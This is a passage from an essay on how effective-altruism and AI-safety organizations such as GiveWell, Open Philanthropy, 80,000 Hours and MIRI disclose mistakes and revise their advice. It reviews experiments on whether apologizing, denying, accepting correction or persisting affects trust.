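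Organizations that choose which errors to list can leave out embarrassing ones. Hoffman, in *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*, compared GiveWell and Open Philanthropy to a three-year-old who is supposed to earn stickers for good behaviour but covers the chart with them herself. His main example was VillageReach, a charity that worked on vaccine logistics in Mozambique and received over $2 million because of GiveWell's recommendation. GiveWell told him by email that it had come to doubt its original conclusion about the charity's pilot programme, but its public page said only that it had dropped the charity because the project could not use much more money. No heading on GiveWell's current mistakes page names VillageReach.

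Hoffman also complained that GiveWell had stopped commissioning outside reviews in 2013. GiveWell has since listed a related mistake, admitting that for several years up to January 2024 it did not consult outside experts often enough. When it did consult them, the experts said its assumptions about how long mosquito nets last might be too optimistic.

### Open Philanthropy decides to explain less

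Until September 2016, Open Philanthropy wrote in depth about most of its grants. Karnofsky had explained in *Challenges of Transparency* (2014) that readers who doubted a claim could follow the links to the evidence, though hardly anyone checked most claims. He said that writing for the public also forced staff to think more clearly.

But he warned that a funder can't report how a grant went without reporting how the grantee performed, and that good organizations might stay away if this made its support dangerous to accept. Some write-ups took months to negotiate.

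Ten days after his essay on changing his mind, Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* that Open Philanthropy would no longer write in detail about every grant. It would also talk less about "transparency", because he thought the word led people to expect too much completeness.

Staff time was a large part of the reason the funder published less. Two blog posts on AI risk had taken more than 70 hours of Karnofsky's time, plus time from many others, and still gave only a broad outline of a case that rested on long conversations with experts. Readers who saw only the outline rarely offered useful criticism, so the funder relied on people who already knew the subject. Programme officers had also stopped writing their recommendations for publication, so other staff had to write a separate public version.

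Karnofsky also worried that in political work, a detailed explanation could help opponents anticipate what a grantee would do next. He feared being misread too, and gave AI as an example. Some people might see the funder as alarmist and hostile to technology, and others as overconfident and obsessed with it. Either reputation could make it harder to hire staff or find partners.

He argued that GiveWell should continue to explain almost everything because it asks the public to follow its recommendations, whereas Open Philanthropy was mainly trying to make good grants. Open Philanthropy would still publish a grants database, annual reviews, some detailed write-ups, and posts about important changes in its thinking.

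These reasons are ordinary for a foundation. In *Information Sharing*, for example, the MacArthur Foundation promises openness but reserves "zones of confidentiality for planning and deliberations". The contrast with GiveWell is weak, because although Open Philanthropy didn't ask the public to copy its grants, it funded so much of AI safety that people treated its decisions as advice anyway. Job seekers and smaller donors who defer to a funder need to know some of its reasons, whether or not it wants them to defer.

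### The cost of not knowing

One LessWrong user argued that Open Philanthropy's silence does harm even if all its decisions are sound. Many people trust it by default. Those who pay closer attention think they should be somewhat wary, but can't tell how wary, so they waste time guessing. A few critics do the exhausting work of raising concerns, and others push back because the critics seem too combative. The user tentatively suggested that the community might take an extra one to three years to agree on what is going on.

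One of those critics had given a 20–25% chance to a theory of conspiratorial behaviour around the OpenAI board crisis, and later agreed that it was mostly wrong. But he thought he had usually been too optimistic about Open Philanthropy's funding decisions. Better explanations might have corrected both his suspicion and his optimism.

Explaining less also affects where future critics come from. One EA Forum commenter pointed out that informed insiders often start as strangers who read something an organization has published. Karnofsky replied that the funder could attract such people by explaining its general approach, without justifying each grant. A general explanation helps readers decide whether they like how the funder thinks, but it's less useful for judging a particular decision, such as the OpenAI grant, for which there is still no published retrospective.

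Some information comes out in places few people will see. Peter Favaloro, who makes grants for technical AI safety, conceded in a forum comment that a shortage of grantmakers had held back this work too much. Gooen wrote in *Ozzie Gooen's Shortform* that he had heard that the funder disbanded or restructured its team for comparing causes within global catastrophic risks in mid-2025. He didn't know of any public announcement, but said he could have missed one. A funder needn't announce every reorganization, but people who relied on those comparisons would want to know whether anyone still makes them.

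### Who has a reason to be candid?

Whether an organization publishes its mistakes depends largely on whom it has to persuade. GiveWell asks the public for money on the grounds that its research is careful, and publishing a list of its errors helps make that claim believable. Open Philanthropy got most of its money from one couple, who could ask for its reasons in private.

80,000 Hours needs readers to trust it, but it gets most of its money from Open Philanthropy, which can check its claims directly. In 2019 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, questioned some of the people whose careers 80,000 Hours said it had changed, and estimated that it had overstated its effect on the careers it tracked by a factor of two. 80,000 Hours called the overstatement the most important mistake it found that year. Publishing the mistake was honest, but Open Philanthropy already knew about it, so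 80,000 Hours would have gained little with its main funder by hiding it.

Openness can also cost an organization money. In November 2021 GiveWell told donors that it expected to hold back about $110 million because it was raising money faster than it could find good enough grants. It ended up holding over $18 million that was ready to give away, plus about $40 million that was not yet available. By then many people believed that GiveWell had more money than it could use, and it found the belief hard to correct. It thinks it raised less as a result. Much of the harm came from the forecast being wrong, but a more secretive charity would not have published it.

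An admission also tells people about errors they would never have noticed. In July 2020 GiveWell uploaded some donors' email addresses to Facebook, in scrambled form, to help find similar people who might give. It deleted the resulting list 18 days later and told the donors, most of whom would probably never have found out otherwise. A charity that keeps quiet about such errors can look better run to someone comparing charities. Giving What We Can's *Our mistakes* therefore sensibly advises readers to look at its work directly as well.

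Some organizations can't disclose everything. Moskovitz wasn't sure what anyone could legally reveal about OpenAI's board, and a company has to consider that somebody may quote its admissions in court. But an organization can usually say that it is leaving something out. The Sentience Institute, a research group whose mistakes page was inspired by GiveWell's, says it omits a few mistakes to protect people's privacy. Even MIRI, which kept its research secret, said that the research had largely failed.

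### When are readers owed notice?

Not every edit needs an announcement. Astral Codex Ten's *Mistakes*, a blogger's list of his own errors, records the times he was fundamentally wrong about a major part of a post, but leaves out spelling mistakes and failed predictions. For advice, a better test is whether someone may have acted on the old version and could still do something about it.

To apply the test, an organization needs some idea of who relied on its advice. In February 2014, a developer's error left out-of-date recommendations on GiveWell's homepage for three weeks. GiveWell checked its records and found that 98 people had gone straight from the homepage to its review of a charity it no longer recommended. The top of that review gave GiveWell's current position, so a short entry on the mistakes page was probably enough.

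Sometimes a note on the document itself is enough. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks*, a review of how past grants turned out, opens with a note that staff found an error 12 days after publication and have corrected the analysis. When an organization knows who received the wrong information, it can write to them. 80,000 Hours did this after about 3,250 people clicked on faulty instructions it had sent out for claiming a free book.

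80,000 Hours was more hesitant when the stakes were higher. In early 2018 some leading people in AI safety told it that researchers in the field should be good enough to get into one of the top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning. 80,000 Hours later settled on the top ten in its published advice, but remained unsure. Some people it had advised in 2017 were still following its older recommendations, and it wasn't confident enough in the newer ones to suggest that they switch. It was glad that their studies would also prepare most of them for other careers. Its uncertainty was a good reason not to tell them to change course. But if it also kept the disagreement from them, its uncertainty didn't justify that, because they had years of work at stake and could have weighed the conflicting advice themselves.

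That same year, 80,000 Hours admitted that an old article on building a career misrepresented its views, and that it should have added a warning a year earlier. It planned to have warnings appear automatically on old articles unless staff switched them off because the advice was still accurate. This is a good default for articles that have simply become dated, but it doesn't tell readers how the advice has changed.

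By this standard, 80,000 Hours should have given readers of its website the same warning about AI companies that it posted on the EA Forum in 2024. Staff had already written the warning, and anyone who had taken a job at one of those companies could still leave.

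## Do people trust organizations less for admitting error or changing course?

An organization that revises its advice without saying so may fear that admitting the change would make readers trust it less. Experiments give this fear some support, but the result depends on what the organization admits. People tend to forgive a failure of skill when someone apologizes for it, and they see a person who accepts a correction as more intelligent. Admitting dishonesty helps much less. People can also trust a leader more for persisting with a project that will probably fail.

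### Apology and denial

Much of the research on repairing trust builds on two experiments by Kim and colleagues. In the first, 200 business students imagined they were hiring a senior tax accountant and watched a filmed interview with a candidate. The recruiter says that people at the candidate's last firm accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. Some students heard that she had not known the tax rules well enough, and others heard that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologized, taking responsibility and promising it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

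Apologizing generally worked better when the candidate was accused of ignorance, and denying the accusation worked better when she was accused of deceit. Kim and colleagues attribute this to people giving more weight to one dishonest act than to one mistake. The candidate loses little by admitting ignorance and gains something by promising to do better, but the same promise helps her little once she has admitted deceit.

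Whether the response suited the accusation had a large effect on how honest the students thought the candidate was, explaining about 19% of the variation. It explained only about 4% of the variation in their willingness to hire her, and made no clear difference to how competent she seemed. These percentages are rough estimates, calculated by squaring the published coefficients.

In the second experiment, 444 students also read a ruling by the state accountancy board that found the candidate guilty or innocent. The pattern held but was weaker, at about 10% for honesty and 1% for hiring. Students generally trusted her less if the ruling contradicted what she had said. Yet on most measures, a candidate found guilty of deliberate misreporting did hardly any worse if she had lied about it than if she had confessed. Kim and colleagues called this irrational and suggested that managers create stronger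 incentives for honesty.

Experiments with fictitious politicians had similar results. In one that Kim and colleagues cite, people watched a staged debate in which one candidate accused the other of sexual or financial misconduct. The accused candidate won more votes by denying the misconduct than by apologizing for it. In another, people thought less badly of a senator who denied taking a bribe than of one who admitted it. Both experiments concern wrongdoing, so they are better evidence of how people react to a broken promise than of how they react to a politician's change of mind about policy.

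*Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007), by the same research team, reports two laboratory studies of saying nothing, with participants from two countries. The results supported the prediction that silence is a poor response to either kind of accusation, since it doesn't dispute guilt or offer any sign of improvement. This is the nearest experiment to a quiet revision, but everyone in the laboratory had heard the accusation. An organization that quietly edits a web page is relying on most readers not to notice. The study suggests that its silence will damage trust once somebody compares the two versions in public.

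Most of these experiments concern individuals, but *An Empirical Examination of Organisational Trust Recovery* compared six ways of winning back customers' trust in organizations after failures of competence or integrity. Apology and denial worked best. Fuoli and colleagues note that specialists in corporate crises have generally recommended apology, whereas the experiments favor denial when people suspect a deliberate breach of trust.

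An organization that openly changes strategy can seldom deny the change, because the old text still exists, but it can deny that the change reflects on its integrity. In Kim and colleagues' films, the faulty tax return was always the same and only the explanation for it varied. Whether admitting fault helped depended on whether the error was presented as a failure of competence or of integrity. Anthropic's dispute with its critics over the promise to pause involved the same distinction, since a badly designed policy is a failure of competence and a broken promise is a failure of integrity.

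### Accepting a correction

*The self-presentational consequences of upholding one's stance in spite of the evidence* (John, Jeong and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when people back down in the face of evidence, starting with a real contest in which 84 entrepreneurs pitched their companies to investors, who asked questions and sometimes contradicted them. Only 20 backed down. The published figures imply that 11 of those 20 reached the final, compared with 11 of the other 64, or 55% against 17%. The paper says those who backed down were 5.87 times more likely to advance, but that is the odds ratio, and their chances were about three times as high. The contest can't show that backing down caused their success, since well-prepared founders may be both readier to concede a point and better at everything else.

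The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 311 online participants. An imaginary entrepreneur had left labor costs out of his forecast, which inflated his projected profits. When an experienced moderator pointed this out, he either corrected the plan or insisted that it was right. Participants thought the entrepreneur who corrected it was more intelligent but less confident, and they were much more willing to let him advance.

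People seem to underestimate how much more intelligent they would look if they changed their minds. In another experiment, 198 participants took a position on a factual question, read evidence against it, and predicted how others would see them if they changed their minds. They expected to look about 0.65 points more intelligent on a seven-point scale. Observers who judged someone else in the same situation put the gain at 1.36 points, about twice as much. If staff at an organization make the same mistake, they will publish too few corrections. John and colleagues also found that people were more willing to back down when fewer others would see it, which suggests that embarrassment deters them too.

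These results need more caution than their design alone requires, because one of the paper's four authors, Francesca Gino, has since faced findings of research misconduct, which she disputes. Uri, Joe and Leif (2023), in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, reported evidence of fraud in four papers she had co-authored and said they believed many more contained fake data. Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino’s Research* describes the retractions and the defamation lawsuit that followed.

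Gino's three co-authors on the 2019 paper replied to Many Co-Authors, a website that asked her collaborators where their data came from. Their entry attributes none of its studies to her, which is somewhat reassuring. But the entry covers three studies, while the paper reports five, and the website's organizers did not check the answers. John and colleagues posted their data, so other researchers can examine them. Until someone repeats the experiments independently, it would be unwise to rely much on this paper alone.

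### Staying the course

Other experiments give organizations a reason not to change course. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, told 429 American adults about a chief executive whose company had finished 90% of a new product when a competitor launched a better one. The executive either paid to finish the inferior product or cut the company's losses. Participants thought the executive who carried on had more integrity and cared more about others, although economists generally advise ignoring money already spent, because no decision can recover it. In earlier studies with similar stories, most people also said they would not put money into such a product when the company had not yet invested anything.

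The researchers then ran a test with 602 people in which money was at stake. Each person received a small bonus and could send any part of it to someone who had supposedly faced the executive's choice. The researchers tripled whatever people sent, and the recipient could return some of it. On average, people sent 60% of their bonus to someone who had persisted and 47% to someone who had stopped.

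This trust was slightly justified. In a third experiment, with 1,589 people, those who chose to persist returned 35% of the money and those who chose to stop returned 31%. The researchers had excluded more than 40% of the people they recruited, mostly or entirely for misunderstanding the instructions, but they reported similar results when they included everyone.

The table puts both sets of experiments on a common scale. Each figure is the difference between the average ratings of someone who changed course and someone who did not, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The figures for John and colleagues come from their published averages.

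| What people judged | Effect of changing course | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an entrepreneur should advance | +0.98 | John and colleagues |
| Intelligence | +0.87 | John and colleagues |
| Confidence | −0.93 | John and colleagues |
| Integrity | −0.41 | Dorison and colleagues |
| Concern for others | −0.40 | Dorison and colleagues |
| Ability | −0.18, which may be chance | Dorison and colleagues |
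| Money entrusted | −0.34 | Dorison and colleagues |

Individuals differ a lot even where the effects are clearer. With a difference of 0.34 standard deviations, a random person who judged the persistent executive would send more than a random person who judged the other executive only about 60% of the time. With no difference, the figure would be 50%.

The two papers are compatible because they describe different situations and measure different things. The entrepreneur had made a factual mistake and looked foolish if he denied it. The executive accepted the facts either way and had to decide what to do about them. John and colleagues did not ask about integrity, so the same announcement could make an organization look both more intelligent and less steadfast.

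Dorison and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the experiment on the science blogger, who gained in perceived integrity by admitting an error. One explanation is that people use "integrity" to mean both telling the truth and acting consistently. The blogger revealed something embarrassing, which is evidence of truthfulness. The executive had nothing to confess, so stopping showed only inconsistency. An organization that announces a failed programme is both confessing and changing its plan, so on this account it will gain more if readers notice the confession than if they notice the change.

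The money already spent also seems to matter. Umphres (2020), in a dissertation that includes an earlier version of the work on trust, found that people rated those who persisted after an investment as more competent, warm and confident, but the pattern reversed when nobody had invested anything. An organization may therefore lose more trust by abandoning a programme after four years than after four months, even if it had just as little reason to continue. The dissertation overlaps with Dorison and colleagues' paper in authors and methods, so it adds detail but is not an independent replication.

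### When health advice turns out to be wrong

*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) describes the closest parallel to changed career advice. In November 2020, 328 British adults were asked to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. One group was told that the vaccine was 60% effective and would make it possible to lift restrictions. The other was told that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that restrictions might be lifted. Both groups then read that the best research put the figure closer to 40%.

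At first, people trusted the announcement equally whether or not the representative admitted uncertainty. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it fell 0.34 further, on the scale used in the table, among people who had heard the confident version. Their willingness to be vaccinated also fell further, by the same amount.

Humility may not explain all of the difference. The 40% result was 20 points below the confident claim but only 10 below the bottom of the range, so the confident speaker was also more wrong. He had also made a firmer promise about restrictions. Participants learned of the error from outside research, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have responded if the government had corrected itself.

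Research in other fields gives partial support. According to a review by Batteux and colleagues, people thought less of financial forecasters who had hidden their uncertainty and turned out to be wrong, but did not withdraw their investments. Intelligence analysts who had admitted uncertainty kept more credibility after a terrorist attack. A study of geological forecasts found no such difference. The financial result suggests that continued donations are not proof of continued trust, because people can lose faith in a forecaster and still think the investment is a good one.

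Outside the laboratory, trust is correlated with a reputation for accuracy. In survey data analyzed in *‘Follow the science’*, people who strongly agreed that scientists had made faulty predictions about coronavirus infections trusted scientists almost 1.9 points less on an 11-point scale than people who strongly believed the predictions were accurate. The gap is large, but the influence may run both ways, since people who already distrust scientists are probably quicker to call their predictions faulty.

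### What makes a change easier to accept

People respond differently to a change prompted by facts than to a change of opinion. When John and colleagues used a question with no correct answer, their result reversed, and people who backed down seemed less intelligent than those who held firm. An older experiment on resisting persuasion had found the same. John and colleagues note that John Kerry's changed position on the Iraq War arguably cost him the 2004 US presidential election, while many people praised the Supreme Court justice Anthony Kennedy for changing his views. These two examples don't show why Kerry suffered and Kennedy did not, but the experiments suggest that it helps to be able to name the evidence for a change.

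Google DeepMind could do that for sparse autoencoders, but MIRI could not for its secret research. None of this shows how much a good explanation helps by itself, because the experiments varied the type of question and not the quality of the reasons. Research on apologies gives a further hint. In a 2025 paper on organizational apologies, Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi cite evidence that an apology seems more sincere if it mentions changes in procedure. They also cite several studies in which apologies restored less trust after failures of integrity than after failures of competence.

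How people judge a change of mind also depends on the job. John and colleagues asked 186 people to choose between a candidate who had changed his mind in a debate and one who had ignored the evidence. When the job was engineering, 73% chose the candidate who had changed his mind, compared with 49% when it was motivational speaking. A research institute is presumably more like the engineer, and a political campaign more like the speaker. If so, MIRI's move into public advocacy took it into work where admitting doubt helps less.

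An audience that dislikes the new position may judge the organization more harshly. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* tested how people responded to the scientific journal's endorsement of Joe Biden. Donald Trump's supporters who learned of it trusted American scientists in general slightly less, while Biden's supporters did not trust them measurably more. The journal was endorsing a candidate rather than reversing a position, but an organization that changes course may face the same imbalance. Dorison and colleagues tested whether people trusted whoever made the choice they would have made themselves, and found inconsistent evidence.

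Who raises the problem first probably also matters. In Kim and colleagues' films, the recruiter raised the accusation before the candidate said anything, and in John and colleagues' experiment, the moderator found the mistake. Nobody forced MIRI's admission in that way, but these experiments did not compare forced admissions with voluntary ones.

The studies also didn't test what happens when someone changes position repeatedly, as MIRI had done before 2020. Dorison and colleagues say their results might differ when people deal with each other repeatedly. A long record of changes could teach readers to expect revisions, and that expectation seems to have helped the cautious vaccine announcement. But the record could also convince readers that the latest plan won't last.

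### Predictions for three kinds of change

The experiments suggest that readers would respond fairly mildly to an admitted research failure. They would probably treat it as a matter of competence, give the organization some credit for its honesty, and think the researchers intelligent for accepting the evidence. The organization would probably lose more trust if it had sounded sure of success, as Soares did in 2018. People who admire persistence may still think worse of researchers who stop after several years.

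The reaction to *changed advice* should depend a lot on how firmly the organization gave the old advice. 80,000 Hours had called jobs at AI companies "complicated" from the start and published experts' disagreements, so its readers had less reason to feel misled than if it had simply recommended the jobs. A reader who saw only a listing on its job board would have missed those caveats and might react more like someone who had heard the confident vaccine announcement. An organization should lose less trust if it points out the change itself than if somebody else reveals it.

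A withdrawn promise should damage trust the most, because an apology will do little to reassure people who see the withdrawal as a breach of integrity. People who accept that the promise was badly designed should be more forgiving. The experiments therefore predict that people will argue over whether the failure was one of integrity or of design, and that they will remain divided if neither side wins. The experiments cannot predict how large each group will be.

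### Strangers in a laboratory

Nearly all of these participants were judging a stranger, often an invented one, from a few paragraphs or minutes of material. Many were students or people paid small sums for online tasks. They gave their opinions immediately and lost nothing if they were wrong. Someone who took a job on 80,000 Hours' advice, or gave money to MIRI for years, has much more at stake and much more evidence about the organization.

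A longer relationship could strengthen or weaken these results. Kim and colleagues expected their findings to hold in longer relationships, but they cited an experiment on cooperation in which admitting a breach worked better than denying it after a short acquaintance, while denial could work better after a long one. In their own experiment, neither admission nor denial restored trust to its original level. But the experiment ended there, and a real organization has years to show whether it has improved.

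Readers of the EA Forum and LessWrong are also unusual in that many of them openly consider changing one's mind a virtue. They may reward an admission that a business student would punish. But an organization risks less by admitting error to such an audience, so the admission is weaker evidence of honesty.
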